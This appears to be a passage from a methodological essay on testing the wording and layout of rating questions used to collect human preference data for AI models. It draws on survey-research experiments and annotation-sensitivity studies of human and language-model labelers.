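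Raters re-read something in 54 percent of trials. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38 percent and to the rejected answer in 25 percent. They returned to the prompt as often as to the rejected answer, although the paper's abstract describes returns to the prompt as rare. When raters re-read, they ended on their chosen answer about three times in four, which de Langis and colleagues take to be a final check before submitting. But people may equally tend to choose whichever answer they have just re-read.

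Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to re-read, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, which about 18 percent of all raters did. Raters who disagreed also moved between sections slightly more often (2.56 moves against 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). These differences are statistically significant, but they are too small to identify when a particular rater is having trouble with a particular pair. The tests also treat the comparisons as independent, although the same people and pairs recur in them, so the evidence is probably weaker than the reported significance suggests.

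Confusion about the question may not explain these patterns, because hard pairs could cause both slow reading and disagreement even if everyone understood "helpful" the same way. Re-reading was unrelated to one measure of difficulty, how similar the two answers were in meaning, but pairs can be hard in other ways. The analysis can't separate these explanations because it covers only the prompt and the answers, not the instructions. de Langis and colleagues chose to study helpfulness partly because pilot participants found its instructions more intuitive than those for the alternative, though that doesn't show they understood them as intended.

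They suggest that developers could use such logs to mark raters who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure. This fits poorly with their own finding that re-reading was associated with agreement. Like a qualification test, it also risks blaming the rater for a fault in the question.

The log for the beef patties item shows how much interpretation a trace needs. The rater who picked the strange answer lingered on the claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The rater may have found the claim funny or may have been trying to make sense of it, and the pause is consistent with either.

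### Following up on eye movements

Eye movements are just as ambiguous, since a long look at a word can mean that the word is difficult, that it is interesting or that the person is careful. Neuert and Lenzner therefore consider eye tracking unsuitable for testing questions on its own. In *Incorporating eye tracking into cognitive interviewing to pretest survey questions* (2016), they used it to help interviewers decide what to ask about.

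Researchers randomly assigned 83 people to one of two kinds of interview about a 52-item questionnaire. In the ordinary kind, 41 people answered on paper with an interviewer present. The other 42 first filled in the questionnaire alone on a computer that tracked their eyes. An interviewer in the next room watched the eye movements live and ticked a box for any of five patterns: a long or repeated look at a word, re-reading a passage, going back from the options to the question, changing an answer, or skipping a question. The interviewer then asked them about the questions where a pattern had appeared. Everyone in both groups also got scripted probes on the same 13 items.

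The eye-tracking interviews turned up 392 problems and the ordinary ones 345, or about one extra problem per person. Under the 15 percent rule that Neuert and Lenzner borrowed from behaviour coding, 25 questions were faulty in the eye-tracking group and 20 in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant, as they had expected with so few people. They still conclude that combining eye tracking with interviews is more productive, but these numbers don't support a conclusion that strong. Eye tracking also wasn't the only difference between the groups, since one group answered alone and went through the probed questions twice.

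The results for individual questions are more informative than the totals. Seven questions reached the threshold only in the eye-tracking group, five of them through probes prompted by odd reading. One of the seven was a statement that people in Germany have the same chances of entering university regardless of gender, ethnicity or social background. Some people's explanations did not match the option they had ticked, and three experts rated this question's problems the most serious among the questions flagged by only one method. A statement that people have to be corrupt to get to the top reached the threshold only in the ordinary interviews, where some participants did not know the word "corrupt".

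Reading time alone identified problem questions fairly well. Of the 13 questions that people looked at longest, 10 had shown problems in the interviews, compared with 3 of the 13 that they looked at most briefly. Someone relying only on reading time would have missed those three. The times were not adjusted for question length, however, so the pattern may arise partly because long questions take longer to read and also contain more to misunderstand.

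People may not be able to explain their own traces even when they see them. *A Comparison of Two Cognitive Pretesting Techniques Supported by Eye Tracking* (Neuert and Lenzner, 2016) compared two ways of interviewing 42 people about six questions. Half saw a video in which a red dot showed where they had been looking on the page, and the other half saw only screenshots of the questions. The two groups reported about the same total number of problems, but the video group reported fewer different ones. Before the experiment, Neuert and Lenzner had worried that people watching their own eye movements might make up reasons for them. A rater who sees a replay of the mouse circling a paragraph could do the same.

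Interviewers who follow up only on odd behaviour will also miss the people whose behaviour looks normal. Marta and Owen, the invented raters who picked the same answer about the deposit for different reasons, could both have read the two answers, looked back at the left one and clicked. Their traces might differ at the tenant's message, which Owen had more reason to re-read. De Langis and colleagues logged returns to the prompt but did not ask raters whose benefit they had in mind, so we can't tell from their data whether such a return indicates anything about a rater's reasoning.

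## What does randomising the wording or layout reveal?

De Langis and colleagues could not separate a confusing question from a hard pair of answers, because all their raters worked from the same instructions. Survey researchers address this with a split-ballot experiment, in which they write two versions of a question and randomly assign each respondent to one. The two groups should hold the same opinions on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the version. The method doesn't rely on respondents hesitating or asking for clarification, so it can detect effects they never notice.

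### Forbidding and not allowing

The best-known example is Rugg's 1941 report of answers to two questions about public speeches against democracy. One question asked whether the United States should "allow" such speeches and the other whether it should "forbid" them, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask*. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a later psychology article, reports that 75 percent of people would not allow the speeches but only 54 percent would forbid them, although the two answers ought to mean the same thing. Later researchers, including Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, kept finding the gap. Schuman and Presser's archive, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (2006), holds data from more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys.

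Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Much later, Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, proposed that the gap comes from indifferent people, who say no to both questions because they don't want to forbid the thing or to endorse it. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this. For example, suppose that 54 percent of Rugg's respondents opposed the speeches, 25 percent wanted them allowed and 21 percent were indifferent. These invented shares reproduce his two figures exactly.

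People might answer "forbid" and "allow" questions differently because the wording calls up different attitudes, or because they fit the same attitude to the answers differently. B. C. Holleman's *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999) describes two experiments on this question, one about the environment and one about ethnic groups. *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* (Holleman, 2006) concludes that people fit the same attitude to the answers differently, so both questions are valid. It then reports ten more experiments on what the answers mean to people. "Yes, forbid" does sound extreme, but that explains only part of the gap. The answers to "allow" questions also have vaguer meanings, so people with the same attitude answer them less uniformly.

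A similar gap could affect preference data. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes research in which people paid more attention to good features when choosing an option and to bad features when rejecting one. Asking raters "which response is worse?" might therefore not reverse the results of asking "which response is better?" In the beef patties example, a rater might pick the mayonnaise answer as better when asked the second question, because it offers more recipes, but as worse when asked the first, because of its claim about weapons.

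### Five layouts for one labelling task

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, applied the method to a labelling task, but they varied the layout and kept the definitions fixed. In late 2022 they recruited 917 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions. Raters decided whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and in every version three people labelled each of the 3,000 tweets.

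| Version | What the rater saw | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet, with both labels and "neither" | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

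Kern and colleagues used the same tweets and definitions in every layout, yet the share of hate speech labels varied by nearly seven percentage points and the share of offensive language labels by more than seven. Layout might matter less for ordinary tweets, because they deliberately included many tweets on which earlier raters had disagreed.

Raters applied both labels least often when they saw them on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. They suggest several reasons for the lower rates. Some raters may have ticked one label and moved on. Listing hate speech first may have affected the choice. Seeing the labels side by side may also have led raters to dwell on the difference. Kern and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations and should have added a sixth version with the labels in reverse order.

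The tutorial may also have contributed. It defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", but told raters that some tweets contain both. A careful rater could conclude that a tweet cannot have both labels, perhaps especially when both are on the screen. An interviewer who asked a few raters to explain the difference between the labels might well have discovered this contradiction. The experiment could not reveal it, because all five groups read the same tutorial.

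Kern and colleagues then tested whether the differences carried over to models. For each version, they trained the language model BERT on 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on the other 750, averaging the results over ten training runs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with a given label and its accuracy on tweets without it. Against test labels pooled from all five versions, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech.

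These effects are real but modest. If each model had learned the quirks of its own layout, it should have done best on test labels from that layout, but it did not. The one-screen model was the worst at predicting offensive language, but most of the test labels came from people who had seen the two questions separately, so it was partly tested on a different task. Developers now build reward models from much larger language models than BERT, and this experiment doesn't show how sensitive those are to layout. The results for the human raters are less likely to go out of date.

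In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, majority labels for hate speech agreed only moderately between versions (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.48 and 0.60). Each version had its own raters, and two groups of people will disagree about hate speech even on identical screens. The experiment did not give any version to two separate groups, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the layout.

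### Order and effort

The order of the questions also mattered. In the last two versions, raters went through all their tweets once for each label. They labelled 59.0 percent of tweets offensive when that round came first and 54.4 percent when it came second. The share labelled hate speech also fell when that round came second, from 33.5 to 31.8 percent. Kern and colleagues suspect that raters got bored or tired, though they did not test this. Raters who have already called a tweet hate speech may also feel they have dealt with it.

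Jacob Beck, one of Kern's co-authors, had led a similar experiment, published in 2022. When raters judged hate speech first and offensive language on a separate screen, they labelled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech and 35.4 percent as offensive language. Kern and colleagues write that the opposite happened when the order changed, but the figures they print (39.3 percent hate speech and 33.8 percent offensive language) don't support that, so they may have swapped the two percentages.

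The order of the items can also affect labels. Eckman and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Beck's 2022 experiment that a very hateful post makes the posts after it seem milder (a contrast effect). The drift in hate-speech labelling mentioned earlier comes from a later experiment by the same group, which Eckman summarises as showing that a change in order can shift labels. Eckman and colleagues recommend showing each rater the items in a random order, which doesn't remove the effect but prevents one order from influencing everybody in the same way.

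In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied people reviewing an AI system's suggestions. According to Eckman's summary, making corrections more laborious led people to accept more of the system's mistakes. Asking raters to justify every disagreement with a suggested label, in the hope of more careful corrections, may therefore lead them to correct fewer errors.

### When the rater is a language model

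Researchers increasingly use language models to label data, so Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested whether layout affects them too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, they gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. They asked for both labels together, in either order, or for each label separately. They put one tweet or six in each prompt, and either did or didn't ask the model how confident it was. Combining these choices gave twelve designs, and every model labelled every tweet three times under each.

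The repetition made it possible to compare agreement within and across designs, which the human experiment did not allow. A model's labels agreed closely when it labelled the tweets again under the same design (median kappa of 0.91) and less closely when the design changed (0.76). A researcher who repeated only one design would conclude that the model was a dependable rater. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent. Much of that range came from the choice of model, since GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8 percent of tweets hate speech on average and GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6 percent.

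Reiter and colleagues compared the models with the human raters from 2022. The share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across the five human layouts and 4.6 points across the six model designs that didn't ask for confidence. For hate speech, the figures were 2.7 and 5.1 points. The comparison is rough because the people and the models used different sets of designs.

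The effects also differed in direction. Asking for both labels together lowered the share that people called offensive by about six points and raised the share that models called offensive by nearly three points. Batches of six raised the share labelled hate speech for three models and lowered it for the other four. Someone who tests a rating screen on people therefore can't assume that a language model will respond to it in the same way, or that one model will respond like another.

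Reiter and colleagues also conclude that a model's stated confidence cannot replace a comparison of designs, but their calibration figures are better than this suggests. Stated confidence differed by only five or six points from the rate at which the model's labels matched its own labels for the same tweets under another design, compared with 16 to 22 points for matches with an individual human rater. A better reason for caution is that asking for the confidence score changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points on average.

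The people and models in these two experiments labelled tweets and did not compare chatbot answers. Neither Kern and colleagues nor Reiter and colleagues varied the wording of the definitions. Survey research suggests that the wording of a preference question would matter. Kern and colleagues note that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones, and "which response is more helpful?" asks for an opinion. A company would have to run its own experiment to measure the effect.

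### How many raters would a wording test need?

Suppose the company wants to compare "Which response is more helpful?" with the rewording suggested earlier, "Which response would do more to help the person who wrote this prompt?" It suspects that the original wording favours longer answers, so it measures how often raters choose the longer one. It wants to be able to detect a fall from 55 to 50 percent. If every judgment were independent, the number needed for each version would be

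n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 judgments per version. A ten-point difference would need about 385 per version.

But judgments from the same rater aren't independent. Somebody like Marta, who likes detail, will choose the longer answer again and again, so her fiftieth judgment adds less information than a new person's first. If each rater judges m pairs and two judgments by one rater correlate at ρ, the company must multiply the number of judgments by

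1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each version needs about 5,400 judgments from 108 raters. The table gives the requirement for other workloads at the same correlation.

| Pairs per rater | Judgments per version | Raters per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 2,260 | 227 |
| 50 | 5,380 | 108 |
| 200 | 17,080 | 86 |

Raising the workload from 50 pairs per rater to 200 reduces the number of raters needed by only 22 and triples the number of judgments. The test needs at least 78 raters per version, however many pairs each person judges. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.05. If it were 0.10, the company would need 185 raters at 50 pairs each. It could estimate the correlation from preference data it already has.

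Shorter sessions may be better value. At the mouse-tracking study's rate of $3 for a session of ten comparisons, paying 227 raters per version would cost about $1,400 in total, plus the platform's fees.

The company needs slightly fewer raters if it shows the same pairs of answers in both versions, as Kern and colleagues did with their tweets. In some pairs nearly everyone prefers the longer answer, whichever version they see. If one version happened to get more of these pairs, the difference could be mistaken for an effect of the wording. With the same pairs in both versions, this variation cancels out. If we take the alpha of 0.25 from the beef patties dataset as a rough measure of how much of the variation in judgments comes from the pairs, the multiplier falls from 3.45 to 3.20 and the number of raters from 108 to 100. If the two versions instead used different pairs, each judged by three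 people, the multiplier would rise to 3.95 and the number of raters to 124.

The pairs still need to be varied, since a test on recipe prompts alone would say nothing about grief.

Giving each rater both versions would save far more, because each person's preference for long answers would cancel out too. But a rater who has just judged pairs by what would help the prompt's writer is likely to interpret "more helpful" the same way. The company would then underestimate the difference between the questions, so showing each rater only one version is safer.

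Kern and colleagues had about 9,000 labels per version, but with some 49 tweets per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the same arithmetic makes these equivalent to only about 2,650 independent labels. The gap in hate speech between 26.8 and 33.5 percent is still about five standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The gap between 29.6 and 28.2 percent, in the two versions that differed only in which question came first for each tweet, is little more than one standard error, so it may well be noise. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93 for this smaller gap, but the published percentages give about 2.1 even if every label is treated as independent.

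### A difference doesn't pick a winner

The 54 and 75 percent figures come from slightly different questions, so neither is the true share of Americans who opposed the speeches in 1941. Someone who needs a single number has to decide which question they meant. Kern and colleagues describe the same choice for labels. If each tweet has one correct label, the layout adds errors to the data. If different layouts produce equally legitimate labels, a model learns a slightly different idea of hate speech from each layout.

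Eckman and colleagues cite the two-screen layout as an example of survey methods improving training data, because raters applied both labels more often and the models did better on several measures. But the team that ran the original experiment, which included two of them, wrote that no version was clearly superior. The team's conclusion is safer, because a higher share of hate speech labels isn't necessarily more accurate, and the one-screen model was marginally ahead on one of the two measures for hate speech (0.806 against 0.803).

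To tell which version of the wording or layout is right, researchers need something outside the experiment to check the answers against. They can compare survey answers about doctor's visits with medical records. Nobody keeps a record of which chatbot response was more helpful, but a company could ask the people who wrote the prompts, or decide in advance which response should win in certain pairs and why.

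Kern and colleagues suggest collecting labels with several layouts, so that the data don't depend on any single one. This makes sense when no version is known to be faulty. It works less well when half the raters take "helpful" to mean helpful to themselves and half take it to mean helpful to the person who wrote the prompt, because a reward model trained on both sets of labels would learn a mixture that nobody intended.

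A question can also be flawed when both versions give the same results. People may misread both in the same way, as could have happened with the hate speech tutorial. Opposite changes can also cancel out. If the new wording moves one rater in ten from the long answer to the short one and another one in ten the other way, the overall shares stay the same. To detect this, the company would have to compare the versions pair by pair, which takes more judgments of each pair. It would also need pairs on which the two readings lead to different choices. Marta and Owen read "helpful" differently but both chose the long answer about the deposit, so a test that used only pairs like that one would show no difference, however many raters took part.

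## Do pretests find real faults, and do the repairs help?

A company that rewords its rating question after a few interviews assumes that the interviewers found a real fault and that the new wording fixes it. Survey researchers have tested both assumptions, but only in a handful of experiments on ordinary questionnaires. They have more often studied whether different methods, or different teams using the same method, flag the same questions, which is easier to measure. Agreement alone proves little, because two teams can agree on a fault that never changes an answer, and teams that disagree may each have found a real fault.

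### Different methods, different lists

In 1994 Stanley Presser and Johny Blair tested one questionnaire with conventional pretests, behaviour coding, cognitive interviews and expert panels, and ran each method more than once. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, summarise the results. Conventional pretests and behaviour coding found the most problems that would affect interviewers, while expert panels and cognitive interviews found the most that would affect data analysts. Behaviour coding gave the most repeatable results but did not show what caused the problems. Expert panels were also fairly consistent and gave the best value for money. Cognitive interviews were less consistent than behaviour coding or expert panels.

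Later accounts agree that the expert panels found the most problems but disagree about whether the cognitive interviewers found the fewest. Yan and colleagues write that the cognitive interviewers found more than the conventional pretests or the behaviour coders. Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth (2005), in *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods*, write that the cognitive interviewers found the fewest.

Rothgeb and colleagues also objected, more basically, that different people had carried out each method, so the differences could have come from the people rather than the methods. They had three organisations (the Census Bureau, the Research Triangle Institute and the research firm Westat) use the same three methods on the same 83 questions about household costs, transport and the environment. Each researcher reviewed one questionnaire by judgment alone, went through a second with a checklist of 26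 possible faults, and tested a third in three cognitive interviews. The team then classified the problems reported for the 15 questions that drew the most criticism.

| Method | How often it flagged a question | Problems in the 15 worst questions | Share about vague or complex content | Share about difficulties for interviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | 52% | 65 | 29% | 9% |
| Checklist | 98% | 198 | 25% | 11% |
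| Cognitive interviews | 49% | 75 | 51% | 0% |

The checklist flagged nearly every question because failing any one of its 26 checks counted as a fault. Rothgeb and colleagues suspect that many of these were false alarms. Expert reviewers and cognitive interviewers each flagged about half the questions, but often not the same ones, and their results had a correlation of only 0.27. The organisations' overall scores for each question had correlations of 0.34 to 0.38.

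DeMaio and Landreth had three organisations conduct cognitive interviews, each using its own methods. According to Presser and colleagues, each organisation had two interviewers hold five interviews apiece on the same questionnaire. Some interviewed people at home and others in a laboratory, and some relied on thinking aloud and others on probes. The organisations' lists of problems overlapped only modestly. The organisation that worked from notes and memory, without listening to its recordings, found the fewest problems and agreed least with a separate group of experts.

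Those experts agreed little with one another. In *Examining expert reviews as a pretest method* (2004), DeMaio and Landreth describe giving the 48 recycling questions to three methodologists, each with at least ten years' experience. They reported 158, 27 and 65 problems. At least two of them agreed on only 21 percent of the specific problems. Because their lists differed so much in length, that figure would have been below 60 percent even if every problem on the two shorter lists had also been on the longest. When each picked the five worst questions, they named twelve different ones, and only one was on all three lists.

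Two competent small teams can produce quite different lists of problems even when every problem is real, so disagreement between them is weaker evidence against pretesting than it seems. Suppose a misreading affects a third of people and an interview reveals it half the time. By Blair and Conrad's formula, a team that holds three interviews, as each organisation did for each questionnaire in the Rothgeb experiment, has a 42 percent chance of finding it. If two equally good teams look for many such misreadings, only 27 percent of those that either team finds will appear on both lists. With ten interviews each, the figure rises to 72 percent, but it is only 25 percent for misreadings that affect one person in ten. Because small teams miss so many real problems, a company gets little reassurance when one of them finds nothing.

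Yan and colleagues cite a 1999 comparison by Willis and two co-authors that found higher agreement than these experiments did. Two organisations' cognitive interviews correlated at 0.68, and repeated behaviour coding correlated at 0.79.

### Do the flagged faults damage the data?

Yan and colleagues tried to answer this by comparing the methods' results with measures of data quality. They wrote three questions on each of five topics: neighbours, reading, diet, doctor's visits and skimmed milk. Five interviewers tested the questions in 45 cognitive interviews, 15 for each question. An interview counted against a question only if both the interviewer and an observer behind a one-way mirror saw a problem. Four experts rated the same questions.

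The team then put the questions in web surveys of 3,000 and 2,410 people. To estimate validity, they correlated the answers with answers to another question that should be related. For diet, the other question was how strongly people favoured "maintaining healthy diet". They estimated reliability for six questions by asking them again about five weeks later.

The cognitive interviews predicted the questions' validity fairly well. A question that asked participants to rate their concern about their diet from 0 to 9 caused trouble in 60 percent of interviews, while one that asked whether they cared strongly, somewhat, a little or not at all caused trouble in none. Answers to the first question correlated at 0.28 with support for a healthy diet, and answers to the second at 0.40. Across all 15 questions, those that caused more trouble in the interviews had lower validity (a correlation of −0.56).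 Questions that the experts rated as worse had slightly higher validity, though chance could explain this. Because there were only 15 questions, the true correlation for the interviews could be anywhere between −0.07 and −0.83, by a rough calculation.

Interviewers were less successful at predicting reliability. They flagged the least reliable of the three questions about neighbours less often than another, which Yan and colleagues had deliberately made vague by asking whether local people would help "other people" rather than "their neighbors". Only the interviews identified the vague question as the worst of the three, but its answers were about as valid and reliable as those to the others.

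The measures were rough, however. Yan and colleagues judged the questions about reading by their correlation with education, and those about doctor's visits by their correlation with the number of prescription drugs people took. Madans and Beatty, in *Discussion* (2012), a reply published with the paper, object that such a test is only as good as the question used for comparison. Both worked at the National Center for Health Statistics, which set up the first cognitive laboratory, so they had some stake in the method's reputation. But the objection is fair, because people can visit the doctor often and take no prescription drugs.

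Other researchers have used pretests to make predictions and then checked them in a survey. In 1997 Willis and Susan Schechter predicted how revising five questions after cognitive interviews would change people's answers. Their predictions held for four of the five in three surveys. Forsyth, Rothgeb and Willis later ran a telephone survey with the questions that had done worst in their comparison of methods. According to Presser and colleagues, the questions that the pretests had marked as hard for respondents caused more trouble, and those marked as sensitive or hard to remember drew more missing answers. Because the team had pooled three methods, the results don't show how much the interviews contributed. The team also mostly measured visible trouble, and people who misread a word like "helpful" may show none.

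### Ten interviews and 2,200 respondents

Lenzner, Hadler and Neuert (2022), in *An experimental test of the effectiveness of cognitive interviewing in pretesting questionnaires*, came closer to testing a silent misreading. They started with a draft question for the German part of a European survey on ageing. It asked people to rate their financial knowledge from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). In early 2020, three interviewers tested this question and 18 other new items on ten people aged 50 or over.

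Some participants took "financial knowledge" to mean complex matters such as the stock market, and rated themselves low. Others thought of managing their own money and rated themselves higher. The designers had meant the term to cover both, especially personal finances. The researchers added a definition that mentioned understanding financial issues and being able to make good decisions about personal finances, with six examples, including budgeting, insurance and tax planning.

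Later that year they randomly assigned 2,200 members of an online panel to the original or the revised question. Immediately afterwards, they asked people what they had considered when answering and gave them a list of options based on the interviews.

| | Original (1,110 people) | With definition (1,090 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Considered mainly complex finance | 26.2% | 22.0% |
| Considered mainly their own finances | 37.8% | 43.4% |
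| Considered both, as intended | 33.9% | 32.7% |
| Average self-rating | 4.28 | 4.42 |
| Correlation with careful money habits | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with life satisfaction | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The survey supported the diagnosis, because people who received the original question split into the three groups that the interviews had suggested. Those who considered complex finance rated themselves 3.74 on average, against 4.52 for those who considered their own finances. The team had expected people who considered both to fall in between, but they averaged 4.50. This was an easy test for the interviews, though, because ten interviews have about a 95 percent chance of including someone with a reading that a quarter of people share. The results also don't quite prove that the reading caused the lower ratings, since people who feel ignorant about money may be the ones who think of the stock market.

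The repair did much less than intended. Lenzner and colleagues predicted that more people would consider both aspects if given the definition, but the share stayed at about a third. They also predicted, correctly, that a definition mostly about personal finances would make people lean towards that aspect. Some respondents may have skipped the definition, as survey respondents often do.

The average rating rose by 0.14 points, as the team had predicted, but the change in how people interpreted the question explains little of the rise. If people with each interpretation had rated themselves as they did under the original question, the average would have risen by only about 0.03 points. The rest may be chance, or the list of everyday tasks may have reminded people of things they can do.

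To test whether the new question was more valid, the team checked whether it correlated better with careful money habits and life satisfaction, which other research has linked to financial knowledge. Both correlations were higher, but the team found neither difference statistically significant. They conclude that cognitive interviewing found a real problem but that the revision was not demonstrably better. The experiment can't rule out a modest improvement, because an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 0.23 and 0.28 would require about 5,500 people per version. Even a higher correlation might not mean a better question, because a definition that turns people's attention to how well they run their own affairs could bring their answers closer to life satisfaction without measuring financial knowledge any better.

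A company that adds a definition of "helpful" to its rating screen could have the same problem. If the definition covers accuracy and tone but gives four examples of tone, raters may well judge mostly on tone.

### Why repairs disappoint

Forsyth, Rothgeb and Willis rewrote 12 of their worst questions and randomly assigned people to the old or new versions. Behaviour coding showed no significant improvement. Interviewers thought the new questions caused fewer problems for respondents but more for interviewers. In DeMaio and Landreth's experiment, three organisations each rewrote the questionnaire, and a fourth tested the new versions in cognitive interviews. Only one of them had fewer problems than the original, according to Yan and colleagues.

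Madans and Beatty suggest that one reason is that no question means exactly the same thing to everybody, and details that help some people can confuse others who understood the original. They would rather have pretesters explain the strengths and weaknesses of each wording than sort questions into good and bad. Willis says that designers improve questions and testing does not. This is true, but it doesn't much help a company that pays for testing to get a better question.

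Presser and colleagues describe a large experiment on the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a US household survey, in which a redesigned questionnaire reduced missing answers and "seam bias", the tendency of reported changes to bunch at the boundary between the periods covered by two interviews. The new version took longer to complete, and because the researchers had changed many things at once, the experiment could not show which changes helped.

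Neither Lenzner and colleagues nor the Forsyth team tested their new questions in a second round of interviews before the experiment. Textbooks recommend this, and Lenzner and colleagues now advise at least two rounds, though they admit that nobody knows how many practitioners have the resources for that. These results are therefore a fair test of a single round of interviews, but it is unknown how much better two rounds would do.

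### Problems that interviewers create

The interview itself may create some of the problems that interviewers report. Presser and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which Paul Beatty found that people had little difficulty choosing an answer when the interviewer steered them back to the question, but considerable difficulty when the interviewer asked them to elaborate. But interviewers may ask people to elaborate when they already seem unsure, which would produce the same pattern.

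In 2004, Conrad and Blair tested a more restrained style of interviewing. Four experienced interviewers worked in their usual way, while four less experienced ones learned to probe only when a participant showed explicit signs of trouble. The usual approach identified many more possible problems, but coders who read the transcripts agreed less often about which were real. Agreement was low for both groups, and the restrained interviewers may have done better partly because they had been taught what counted as a problem.

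On a rating task, interviewers this restrained would miss some misreadings. Marta, the invented rater who judged an answer by how much it taught her, never hesitated over "helpful", so a restrained interviewer would not have asked whose benefit she had in mind. A company can cheaply check a suspected false alarm by putting a written probe to a few hundred raters, but it can't check a misreading that no interviewer has heard. Interviewers who ask too much are probably better than those who ask too little, provided that someone checks what they find.

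Analysts also disagree about what counts as a problem. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, the three interviewers who held the most interviews differed widely in which questions they found troublesome, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.33. Small samples again explain some of this disagreement, because an interviewer with nine interviews would have heard each question only about three times. Madans and Beatty object to counting problems because a count gives a trivial imperfection the same weight as a serious one and leaves out the interviewer's explanation of what the question meant to people. They add that standardising interviews for an experiment removes the interviewer's freedom to follow up the unexpected, which may be the method's main strength.

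These points make cognitive interviewing harder to evaluate, but it still needs to be evaluated. Madans and Beatty accept that a method should lead to measurably better questions. The evidence for cognitive interviewing is weakest on whether it does this.

### How much confidence each method has earned

Behaviour coders get the most consistent results when they repeat a test, and a high rate of trouble is good evidence that people are struggling with a question. But they miss silent misreadings and have little to code when people enter ratings on a screen.

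Findings from cognitive interviews are fairly trustworthy when several people independently misread a question in the same way, and less so when one person mentions a difficulty after a pointed probe. The interview results also showed some connection with validity, while the expert reviews in the same experiment did not. Consulting one expert before the interviews is still worthwhile because it catches obvious faults cheaply, but DeMaio and Landreth doubt that a single reviewer is enough. A checklist that flags nearly every question is useful mainly as an aid to drafting.

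A split-ballot experiment is the most trustworthy way to learn whether a new wording changes the answers, though not whether it improves them.

Repairs deserve the least confidence, whichever method prompted them, so it makes sense to save some interviews for testing them. Suppose a company can afford twenty interviews and is worried about misreadings that affect a third of raters and come out in half the interviews with them. Twenty interviews on the draft question would have a 97 percent chance of finding such a misreading, and ten would have an 84 percent chance. If the company uses the other ten to test the rewording, it also has an 84 percent chance of catching a new misreading that is as common and as easy to detect.

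## What testing is done before preference data are collected?

Experiments on ordinary questionnaires suggest interviewing a few people about a draft question, rewording it and interviewing again. Teams that collect preference data also run tests beforehand, sometimes elaborate ones, but they mostly test the raters. They compare practice answers with answers chosen in advance, include absurd options to catch people who aren't reading, and remove those who fail. Some teams also pilot the whole procedure on a small scale. Asking raters what they took the question to mean plays little part in the procedures these teams describe.

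### Three early projects

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI screened applicants with a qualification test, based partly on how often their judgments matched its researchers'. It also revised the instructions, which changed the question raters were answering, but only after they had started work. The same rater could therefore have judged two pairs under different instructions.

Anthropic used a looser procedure for its 2022 dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and largely let raters decide what the two words meant. Although raters had no definitions to misread, interviews would still have shown how they understood the words, and so what the reward model was learning.

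*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists agreement figures for the three projects: 73.0 percent for the summaries, 77.3 percent for InstructGPT and 63.0 percent for Anthropic. These figures can't establish that defined terms and screened raters raise agreement by ten points or more, because each measures agreement between different kinds of people. OpenAI's summaries figure is for pairs of its own researchers, its InstructGPT figure is for raters it hired without the screening test, and Anthropic's is for researchers paired with raters. The answers also differed between projects, and people agree less when two answers are almost equally good, however clear the question.

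### Testing the raters

Two more recent projects describe their preparations in detail. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta collected through a labelling company in 2025. In its 233,319 comparisons, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four answers. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models built by a group of research institutions, with a preference dataset of about 57,000 pairs. The table sorts the two projects' main preparation steps by what each one tests.

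| Step | Project | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks with attention tests mixed in | Community Alignment | Whether the rater reads the answers |
| Written reasons for choices, graded for quality | Community Alignment | Whether the rater makes an effort |
| Survey of 15,000 people, using hand-picked answers | Community Alignment | The answers that raters choose from |
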